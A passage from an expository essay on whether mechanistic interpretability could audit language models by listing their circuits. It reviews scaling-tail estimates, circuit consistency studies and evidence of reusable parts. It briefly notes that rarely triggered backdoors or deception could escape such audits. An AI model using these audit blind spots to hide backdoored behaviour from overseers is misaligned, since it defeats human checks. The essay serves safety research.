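or ten billion. An auditor who checked one task per second would need about 317 years. But the list of parts has only 100 entries. If the auditor also checked every ordered pair of parts, to see how the output of one affects the next, that would add 10,000 entries. A list of tasks is hopeless here, and a list of parts is not.

The example overstates the number of distinct tasks, because many of the ten billion chains would do nothing useful and others would be equivalent to one another. The list of parts is useful only if each part works the same way wherever the model uses it, and if examining pairs of parts is enough to catch the ways they interfere with one another.

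A model's size also limits how many separate circuits it can hold. If a model with a trillion parameters had a separate circuit for each of ten billion tasks, each circuit would have only 100 parameters. A model that could do all these tasks would almost certainly have to reuse some parts across tasks. But there could still be many shared parts, and a person might not be able to recognise them.

Whether circuits carry over between tasks in real models is an empirical question, and the answer seems to depend on what the circuits are made of. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of neurons were task-specific, while circuits made of whole components were not.

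### How much a long list leaves out

Even without a complete list, an auditor might hope to cover nearly everything by starting with the most common behaviours. How well this works depends on how quickly behaviours become rarer further down the list. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a hypothesis from which one can estimate this. They suggest that a model's knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, and a model has either learned it or not. Well-trained models learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequency of use follows a power law, so that the k-th most used skill has frequency

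p(k) ∝ 1 / k^(1+α).

The share of use that falls outside the first n skills is the sum of p(k) for all k greater than n. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

share left out ≈ n^(−α) / (α · ζ(1+α)),

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which appears because all the frequencies must add up to 1. The denominator is close to 1 when α is small and about 1.6 when α is 1, so n^(−α) is good enough for a rough estimate.

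| Skills on the list | Share left out if α = 0.08 | Share left out if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58% | one in a thousand |
| 1,000,000 | 33% | one in a million |
| 1,000,000,000 | 19% | one in a billion |

A million entries cover almost everything if α = 1, but leave out a third if α = 0.08. At α = 0.08, making the list ten times longer reduces the remainder by only about 17%, so reducing it to 1% would take about 10²⁵ entries.

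Michaud and colleagues got the low value of α by measuring how slowly loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, falls as models grow. They assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a model ten times larger learns ten times as many skills. The part of its loss that more skills could remove then shrinks in proportion to n^(−α). They measured an exponent of 0.083 in six models of the open Pythia family, leaving out a seventh, larger model that did not fit the trend. If their hypothesis is right, the fact that language models improve slowly with size suggests a long tail of rarely used skills.

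Michaud and colleagues also tried to observe the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped together those for which training would adjust the model's weights in a similar way, since predictions that rely on the same skill should depend on the same weights. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 predicted from the loss measurements, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. That uncertainty is large for an auditor, because a list of a million skills would leave out about a third of use if the slope is −1.08, but only about 4% if it is −1.24 (α = 0.24).

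The calculation rests on several other assumptions:

- Each prediction relies on one skill. Michaud and colleagues found that for most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes, which suggests that many skills contribute.
- The list of skills never ends. A real model has learned a finite number. If it had learned only the first billion, about a sixth of its skill use would fall outside the first million.
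- Auditors find skills in order of frequency. Researchers have tended to choose circuits that are easy to study, so a real list of the same length would cover less.
- Skills are independent of one another. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, might be more realistic.

### Later tests of the quantization model

Some later results support the idea that models improve by adding skills, though not always in its original form. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but that loss usually falls faster with training steps than the model predicts. The paper's own "domino" model, in which skills are learned in sequence, seems to match published results on training steps better. The paper does not claim to fully describe how models scale.

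In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters with repeated passes over a limited stock of text. The Chinchilla scaling law adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that having less text raises loss by the same amount in small and large models. Xu and colleagues found that the increase was greater in larger models. They devised a law based on the skill-learning view, in which size and data jointly limit what a model learns. It fitted both their results and another group's data better than either the Chinchilla law or a law taken from the quantization model. This is evidence that thinking in terms of skills helps to predict loss, but a formula can fit a loss curve well even if the model has no discrete skills.

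*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quanta researchers recover often do not correspond to interpretable skills, and that the hypothesis leaves dependencies and composition between skills largely unexplored. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from training snapshots that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

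This objection matters more to an auditor than the exact value of α. Michaud and colleagues write that if their hypothesis is correct, "understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta". The auditor would have to enumerate the whole tail if each rare skill is a separate module, but the list of parts may be short, even with a long tail of tasks, if rare skills are mostly new combinations of common ones. We cannot tell which is true from the shape of the loss curve.

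### Common circuits and important ones

A common reply to the enumeration argument is that a minority of circuits probably produce most of a model's behaviour. Some researchers add that serious deception would need many parts of a network to act together, and so would show up in those circuits. The tail calculation partly supports the reply. Even with α = 0.08, the 3,300 or so most used skills account for half of all use.

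But how often a circuit is used doesn't show how important it is. A backdoor that is triggered once in a billion prompts adds almost nothing to the total, while much of the missing third could be harmless trivia, such as the names of side streets. Even if a list covers all but one use in a million, a model that makes a billion predictions will go outside the list about a thousand times, and the calculation doesn't show what happens in those cases.

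*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* describes the same problem with measuring explanations by how much of a model's performance they preserve. One participant in the discussion pointed out that, measured from a baseline model whose components' outputs are replaced by averages, GPT-2 small already gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance on ordinary text. Much of that improvement comes from basic grammar and common phrases. By the participant's rough calculation, an explanation that preserved less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5, and so could miss everything that made GPT-4 more capable, and more of a concern, than its predecessor. The participant therefore put the threshold for explanations at about 99%.

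The defender of the field replied that GPT-4 was much better in a few crucial places rather than slightly better everywhere, and that researchers might understand those places without explaining 99% of the whole. Even if so, a high overall percentage would not show that they had understood those places. The debate's best example of an explanation that covered a full range of text was for a single attention head in GPT-2 small, which mostly suppresses the copying of earlier words. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's contribution, and a more specific version recovered 30–40%.

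### The complexity critique

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the bottom-up approach for more general reasons in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers. They argue that large models are complex systems, with countless weak and nonlinear connections between their parts. Scientists rarely understand such systems by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

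Their second argument is about compression. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, but a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could describe what the model does, someone could probably have built a far smaller model to do it. An explanation short enough to grasp must therefore leave out the edge cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often lie in those cases.

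The point about edge cases supports much the same conclusion as the tail calculation without requiring skills to be discrete. The point about human memory is less of a problem for an audit, because software can search a database of a million circuits for the few that bear on a question. A model built from shared parts could also have a fairly short parts list even if its behaviour as a whole were too varied to summarise. Hendrycks and Hiscott would reply that the existence of parts people can understand is only an assumption.

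Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Researchers once found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". That verdict now looks too harsh, because developers have since begun to use internal evidence in their assessments, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos 5. However, this evidence does not come from a complete list of circuits.

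They instead recommend representation engineering, which they have used in their own work. The method is to find patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a characteristic such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. This removes the need to list circuits, but edge cases remain a problem because a pattern that tracks honesty in most situations may not track it in an important one.

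### What it costs to find a circuit

The argument assumes that every circuit takes substantial effort, which was clearly true a few years ago. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which DeepMind researchers needed months to find the parts involved in a single task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts explained the model's performance less well. Software has since taken over much of the work of locating circuits, by removing connections one after another or estimating how much each contributes, but people still had to explain what the located parts do.

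AI agents can now do some of the work of explaining circuits. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested them on 84 small transformers that carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting, so the correct explanations were known. The agent received the location of each circuit. For each component, it examined the activations, proposed a role, and wrote and ran code to test the proposal by intervening on the component. If the test failed, it could try again, up to three attempts in total. Khan and colleagues also gave three of the agents a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model.

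| Model behind the agent | Type of role correct | Task described correctly | Code ran without error | Correct roles in Llama 3 8B | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 | $0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 | $0.40 |

These prices are far lower than the cost of months of a research team's time, but they cover only explaining circuits that someone had already located. The circuits were also small, averaging about two components each, compared with 26 attention heads in the indirect-object circuit. The role types were five broad categories. Judges scored the agents' full descriptions of each component from 0 to 1, and the best average was 0.59.

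The agents usually proposed roles that fitted their observations but checked them poorly, with tests that were often incomplete or failed to run. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but was the worst of these three at running them. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the most tasks correctly on the small transformers but did worst on Llama, where it often mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes of it. An agent's score on circuits with known answers is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a real model.

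Without a fixed procedure, an agent may not test its explanation. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and let it choose its own method. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the model, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. Its task descriptions were as accurate as the structured agent's, so a reader could not tell from their accuracy that about half lacked causal evidence.

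We also can't easily tell how well agents explain circuits that have no known answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on six circuits that human researchers had already explained, and its explanations seemed competitive with theirs. But the model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published results, and it could guess others from superficial clues. The human explanations were not always reliable either. Researchers had labelled one head in a small model a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

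All these agents ran on models that newer ones have since overtaken. In *Slaying the Hydra*, a circuit discovery paper from October 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were among the models that debugged the code and ran the experiments. The human researchers designed the experiments and interpreted the results themselves. This division of work was one team's choice and does not show the limit of what the models could do.

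At the prices Khan and colleagues report, agents could explain a million small circuits for $400,000 to $1.8 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. The most accurate agent in their benchmark got about one task description in six wrong. At that rate, the list would contain about 170,000 errors, and auditors would need some way to find them. With 100 primitives, explaining all ten billion chains of five would cost $4 billion to $18 billion. Explaining only the primitives would cost less than $200, so auditors could afford to have many agents check each one independently.

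## Whether a circuit describes its task

Each entry in a list of circuits has to describe a particular task. The usual tests check whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, but a circuit can pass both without describing its task. The model may rely on partly different units from one example of the task to the next, in which case no single entry can describe the task. It may also rely on much the same units for everything it does, in which case the entry describes the model in general and would look the same for any other task.

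### Measuring consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani propose two further tests. Consistency measures how much the same units recur across examples of one task. Specificity measures how much more removing a task's circuit harms that task than it harms other tasks.

To measure consistency, they find a separate circuit Cᵢ for each example. In their main results, it contains the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least half of the examples' circuits. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that S covers:

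consistency = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

To measure specificity, they set the activations of a circuit's units to zero and record how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses on task A:

specificity gap = loss on A without A's own circuit − average loss on A without another task's circuit.

Suppose a researcher finds circuits of three units each for four addition problems: {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, e} and {a, c, f}. Units a, b and c each appear in at least half of these circuits, so they form the task's circuit. It covers all of the first problem's circuit and two thirds of each of the others, which gives a consistency of 75%. Now suppose removing a, b and c lowers the model's accuracy on addition by 50 points, while removing the circuits for two unrelated tasks lowers it by 40 and 30 points, an average of 35. The specificity gap is 50 − 35 = 15 points. A gap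 of zero would mean that removing another task's circuit lowers accuracy on addition as much, on average, as removing addition's own circuit.

### Components recur, neurons do not

Li and Subramani tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used 1,000 examples of each task to find circuits and another 200 to test them. Their two methods for finding circuits, EAP-IG and RelP, use gradients to estimate the result of activation patching for all units at once. They ran each method on whole components and then on individual MLP neurons.

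| Units | Discovery method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component-level circuits are therefore consistent but barely specific. The reason is easy to see in Gemma 2 2B, which has 234 components, so an example's circuit has room for about 24. The model has 26 MLP blocks, and with EAP-IG these made up over 90% of the circuits' components. The circuit for any task was close to a list of all the model's MLP blocks, and removing them would break every task. Attention heads had a larger share in the Llama and Qwen models, but the EAP-IG gap did not exceed 2.7 points in any model. The average RelP gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, with about 13 points each.

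Neuron-level circuits are specific, but the neurons that recur make up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. On most tasks, removing these neurons still did far more damage than removing the same number of randomly chosen ones. The indirect-object task was an exception, as the model could still answer correctly without any of its recurring neurons.

In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features did not combine the strengths of neuron-level and component-level circuits, even though a feature is supposed to stand for one thing wherever it appears. They were about as specific as neuron-level circuits, but their average consistency was 17%, compared with 9% for neurons and over 90% for components in the same model. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where consistency rose from 4% to 41%.

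In the indirect-object task, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own most important features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. An auditor who studied only the recurring features would have missed the ones that select the name.

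A model can have a stable procedure even if the small units it uses vary from one input to the next. Many of the arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found respond only to sums that meet a narrow condition, so the model can use different neurons for two sums even if it handles both the same way.

The disagreement between the two discovery methods is harder to explain away, because changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of units that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. At the component level, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

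The contrast between components and neurons remained when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. They did not test larger models, or tasks that need several steps or long answers.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Two circuits can look different and still compute the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a task that requires only copying. Given the prompt "A B C D … A B C", the model must continue with D. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were in the model's training text, using four frequency bands and a control sample. They made three separate datasets for each of these five conditions and found a circuit for each dataset in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

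Their circuits are sets of connections between components. The discovery method, ACDC, tests the connections one by one and discards those whose removal hardly changes the model's output. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands, a small but statistically reliable difference. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also had more connections. A researcher who extracted one circuit per band would see that most of the connections differed, and might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by separate mechanisms.

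Makou and colleagues checked this by starting with a core of connections found in all five conditions, adding the connections found only for one band, and measuring accuracy on every band. In the largest model, these additions raised accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. The gain on the other bands was 97% of the gain on their own band, compared with 81% in the smallest model. Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. A larger core, containing every connection found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model.

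Makou and colleagues also copied activations between prompts. In the four larger models, overwriting the activation at the final position made the model give the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. The circuits look specialised, but their computations do not differ in any way the tests could reliably detect, a mismatch the researchers call "phantom specialization".

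A common way of scoring circuits can hide this. A strict test lets information flow only along the connections the discovery method selected. A looser test keeps all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one selected connection. The core's measured accuracy was between 0.22 and 0.85 higher under the looser test, with the largest increase in the largest model. Most circuit studies use the looser test, so some published circuits may be less complete than their scores indicate.

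To check whether the tests could detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, directly removing attention heads and MLP blocks confirmed that different parts handled the two rules. The same tests then gave a very different result from before. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions under one rule, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

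The study covers one family of models, and a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement repeated only the main comparisons. Copying a word requires the same thing whether the word is common or rare, so this was a favourable setting for finding a single mechanism. ACDC keeps or removes each connection at all prompt positions at once and treats each component as a whole, so it could have missed specialisation at particular positions or within components. The control models had two clearly separate routes, but mechanisms in an ordinary language model may be more entangled.

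### Many explanations that pass the same tests

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained MLPs on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In one network with only two hidden layers of three neurons each, many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error. A single circuit also had several valid interpretations in terms of logic gates. When the researchers started from a candidate algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm passed an intervention test perfectly, and the same algorithm fitted in more than one place.

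Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control the network. That is reasonable for many uses, but an auditor needs predictions about inputs outside the test set. The networks Méloux and colleagues studied had so few possible inputs that the experiments could cover them all. In a language model, two explanations could agree on every tested prompt but make different predictions about an untested prompt that matters to the audit.

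Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that perform the same task. They set every connection outside a circuit to zero and penalised the search for reusing connections it had already chosen. For the indirect-object task, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one every time. The two circuits shared only 96 connections. Even without the penalty, the circuits found by twenty searches from different random starting points had only 20 connections in common.

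Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. But some of their results suggest that the connections shared between circuits matter disproportionately. Removing the smaller of two circuits left 1,193 of the larger one's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give. If the two circuits were independent mechanisms, the larger one should still have worked, unless the other remaining connections interfered. The 11 connections common to all of twenty circuits achieved over 90% accuracy on their own.

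The overlap between circuits also depends on what the search must preserve. With another discovery method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of indirect-object circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the search had to preserve just the choice between the two names, and 0.34 when it had to preserve the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues attribute the greater overlap to keeping connections that the task does not need. The difference may also arise because the easier target admits subgraphs that get the right answer in a different way from the model. Auditors want to know what the model itself does, so the stricter target seems better for them.

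### Several mechanisms under one name

Some variation between circuits follows differences in the prompts. In the indirect-object task, the person who gives can be named first or second. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding the signals that made attention heads attend where they did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups that followed the wording of the sentence.

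One of GPT-2's name-mover heads took part in both groups but received different signals in each. After "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", it responded to a signal that marked Kelly as the second item in a pair. When the correct name came first, that signal was no use, and the head relied on more general cues about parallel structure. The same component can therefore appear in every example's circuit while using different information, so high consistency among components does not guarantee a single mechanism. Language models wrote and judged the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues consider the descriptions suggestive.

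Results from Chen and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they excluded three important connections from the search, they found no good circuit for the indirect-object task as a whole, but they still found good circuits for each order of the names separately.

Ordinary circuit discovery would not reveal such a split. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two tasks in one dataset. One task was addition. In the other, the model was told which object was in which box and had to name the contents of one box. A faithfulness score of 1 means a circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it matches a model with its components ablated. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes. A circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, although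 nearly all its connections came from the circuits found for each task separately. A high score therefore cannot show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter within single tasks, and tested whether the circuit from one version worked on another. Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. For the boxes task in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit that scored 0.93 when the question concerned the first object in the list scored 0.27 when it concerned the eighth. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because a one-way failure could also occur if one version needs everything the other needs and something more. Their threshold for failure allowed for chance variation in the test prompts, but not for the variation between repeated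 extractions that Makou and colleagues measured.

### What the list would have to contain

Circuits found for one task might differ because the model has no stable mechanism for it, or because discovery methods choose arbitrarily among equivalent subgraphs. The evidence on copying clearly favours the second explanation. Results on the indirect-object and boxes tasks suggest an intermediate case, in which mechanisms are stable within a family of prompts but one task name covers several families. No study here shows a model using a new mechanism for each example. The neuron-level results of Li and Subramani are compatible with all three possibilities.

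The enumeration argument would be weaker if the choice of circuit were arbitrary. One of its premises is that the circuit for one task reveals little about how the model performs others. Low overlap between circuits for different tasks supports this only if circuits for the same task overlap more. The list would also need only one entry per mechanism, however many different-looking circuits the software found. The auditor would still have to be careful about claiming that a mechanism is absent, because finding one harmless circuit for a behaviour would not rule out another mechanism that produces it.

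If tasks divide into families, the list of tasks grows, and auditors do not know in advance where the divisions are. Few people would guess, for example, that swapping two names changes the mechanism. If there were no stable mechanisms, listing tasks would be hopeless, because an entry based on a thousand examples might not apply to the next example.

Averaging over examples also hides rare mechanisms under every reading. A circuit made of units that recur in at least half of the examples will leave out a backdoor that operates on one example in a thousand.

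An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by combining the methods of these studies. Researchers would sort a task's examples into groups that the model might handle by different mechanisms, and extract several circuits from each group. They would then test each circuit on examples from its own group and from the others, with only that circuit's connections active.

| If the cause is | Circuits work on new examples from their own group | Circuits work on other groups |
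|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary choice among equivalent subgraphs | Yes, even when they overlap little | Yes |
| A separate mechanism for each group | Yes | No, in either direction |
| No stable mechanism | No | No |

Makou and colleagues found the result in the top row for copying and the result in the middle row for their models with two rules. The test is most needed for neuron-level circuits. Li and Subramani measured the damage from removing these circuits, but did not run one example's circuit on another example.

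Success across all groups would not show whether the model runs several redundant pathways or the method is finding different fragments of one. Makou and colleagues note that telling these apart would require removing several circuits together. If the behaviour survived the removal of either of two circuits but not of both, the circuits would be redundant pathways, and an auditor would have to find both to disable a dangerous behaviour.

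### Standards for a circuit claim

Interpretability research has no widely enforced standard for checking claims about circuits. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model could not have known which of the first two to trust.

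Most of the proposed checks respond to the failures above. Li and Subramani propose adding consistency and specificity to the usual tests. Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit on the conditions used to find the others, and scoring it with only its selected connections active. They also suggest extracting at least three circuits and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. Studies that pool models of different sizes should, they argue, report results for each model as well, because pooling produced strong correlations that disappeared or reversed within individual models. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each one before looking for a circuit.

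Lan and colleagues also recommend testing explanations on random slices of data and reporting the failures, varying the corrupted prompts used for patching, and running interpretability methods on random networks to make sure they find nothing there. They propose a public platform where people could post replications and objections at any time and gradually turn them into guidelines. They warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

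These checks would increase the compute needed for a long list. Extracting the 75 copying circuits took Makou and colleagues about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten per circuit, in models far smaller than frontier models. At that rate, extracting three circuits for each of a million tasks would take about 29 million GPU-hours. EAP-IG needs less compute, but in the four larger models its circuits reached only 2–15% accuracy at the same size as ACDC's. With either method, finding circuits adds to the cost Khan and colleagues report for explaining them.

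## Evidence that models reuse parts across tasks

An auditor can study a model's parts instead of its tasks only if the model has primitives. Researchers have found candidate primitives in models with 58 million to 405 billion parameters. The evidence is much stronger for some candidates than for others.

### Three tests for a primitive

Three tests, in rising order of strength, can help to grade this evidence:

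- **Overlap:** The same units appear in the circuits for two tasks.
- **Transfer:** Researchers find a unit in one task, then transplant or repair it in another, and the second task changes as they predicted.
- **Prediction:** Researchers use what they know about the parts to predict the model's behaviour on a combination that they did not use to find those parts.

In the earlier example of a model that names capitals for landmarks and national parks, an attention head passes the overlap test if it is in the circuits for both. It passes the transfer test if copying its activation from a question about the Eiffel Tower into one about a Japanese park makes the model answer "Paris". It passes the prediction test if researchers can predict how the model will answer a new kind of question that uses the head, such as one about the country where a dish originated. The prediction test matters most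 to auditors because they have to make claims about tasks that nobody has tried.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that similar tasks share many attention heads, but that a head used in several tasks often produces different outputs in each, so counting shared heads can overstate reuse. It can also understate reuse. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied models' tendency to repeat material from the prompt. Searches based on different kinds of relation returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a common component whose effect carried over from one kind of relation to another.

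### Induction heads and function vectors

The best-known candidate for a primitive is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to B and copies it as the likely next token. This works for almost any A and B. Chen and colleagues cite this matching and copying as concrete evidence that transformers contain reusable algorithmic primitives. The operation also contributes to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt.

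However, models do not always use the same heads for the same task. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined induction, factual recall and the indirect-object task in models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. In models with standard attention, the circuits were spread across tens to hundreds of heads, and the most important heads changed between easy and hard inputs. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share part of their computation, one or two heads accounted for most of the circuit's effect.

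Function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024, represent whole tasks. For example, a prompt might give several words with their antonyms and then a new word. A small number of attention heads carry information about which task the examples in such a prompt demonstrate. Researchers combine the outputs of these heads into one vector, and when they add it to a prompt with no examples, the model performs the task. The vector therefore transfers the task to a new context, but later work found that vectors for the same task can differ between prompt formats even when they change behaviour.

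*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) set a stricter standard by fixing the candidates and pass criteria in advance. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, had to give the next, previous or mirror-image item in a series of numbers, letters or binary strings. Using a number, Shan subtracted the model's activations for "next" from those for "previous", then added the result to its activations on a prompt asking for the letter after "i". If the operation carries over from numbers to letters, the answer should move from "j" towards "h".

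Only one of 36 candidate transfers passed both rounds of testing, but most of the others never reached the causal test because the model could not do the underlying tasks reliably enough. Five of the 12 candidates that qualified in the first round passed, as did three of the six that qualified in the second.

### A repair in GPT-2 Medium

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether the indirect-object circuit also serves a second task. They first reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model where Wang and colleagues had found it. In the second task, the model is given a list of three objects with their colours and must name the colour of one of them. In both tasks, the model must choose one of several items in the text and copy it.

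The two circuits contained 32 attention heads between them and shared 25, or 78%. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two. The circuits differed mainly in how they guided the mover heads, which copy the answer. In the indirect-object task, inhibition heads steered them away from the repeated name. In the colour task, another group of heads pointed them towards the object in the question. The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one.

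GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but chose correctly only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that the inhibition heads would help if they targeted the wrong colours. They forced three of these heads to split their attention between the two wrong colours, and did the same with a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

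The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because Merullo and colleagues had to know which colours were wrong to direct the heads. Redirecting only the score-lowering head raised accuracy to 78.1%, and that head only had to lower the scores of the wrong answers. The effect on the mover heads, which the researchers did not alter, is more informative. After the repair, these heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the answer. This was predictable from the indirect-object circuit, so the result passes the transfer test.

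Later work found that the indirect-object circuit also handles variations of its prompt, with some extra connections. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews both findings and concludes that they show reuse can occur, but that researchers shouldn't assume it will or won't occur in a new setting.

### Joining circuits together

If circuits are built from reusable parts, researchers might be able to combine them to perform new tasks. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, and found a circuit of neurons for each. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. Some of this overlap would arise by chance. If two circuits are random selections that each contain a share p of the neurons, the expected overlap is about

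p / (2 − p).

The overlap expected by chance is 0.11 for two circuits that each contain a fifth of the neurons, and 0.24 for two that each contain 39%, the size of the largest circuit. Overlap also didn't reliably show whether circuits did similar things. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and moving its first symbol to the back had some of the highest overlaps, at 0.36 to 0.42, but did comparatively poorly on one another's tasks.

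Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either. One pair combined a circuit that repeats a string with one that reverses it. Neither circuit alone could perform the "echo" operation, which adds a second copy of the last symbol, but the merged circuit did so with 78% accuracy. The merged circuit was worse at copying a string, with 80% accuracy compared with 90% for the repeating circuit alone.

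This does not pass the prediction test, because nobody could have worked out the new ability from what the two circuits do. Repeating "A B C" and then reversing the result gives "C B A C B A", whereas an echo gives "A B C C". Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit shifts the activations towards a state in which the model can perform another task it had learned. An auditor could therefore describe each circuit well and still miss an ability that the two have together.

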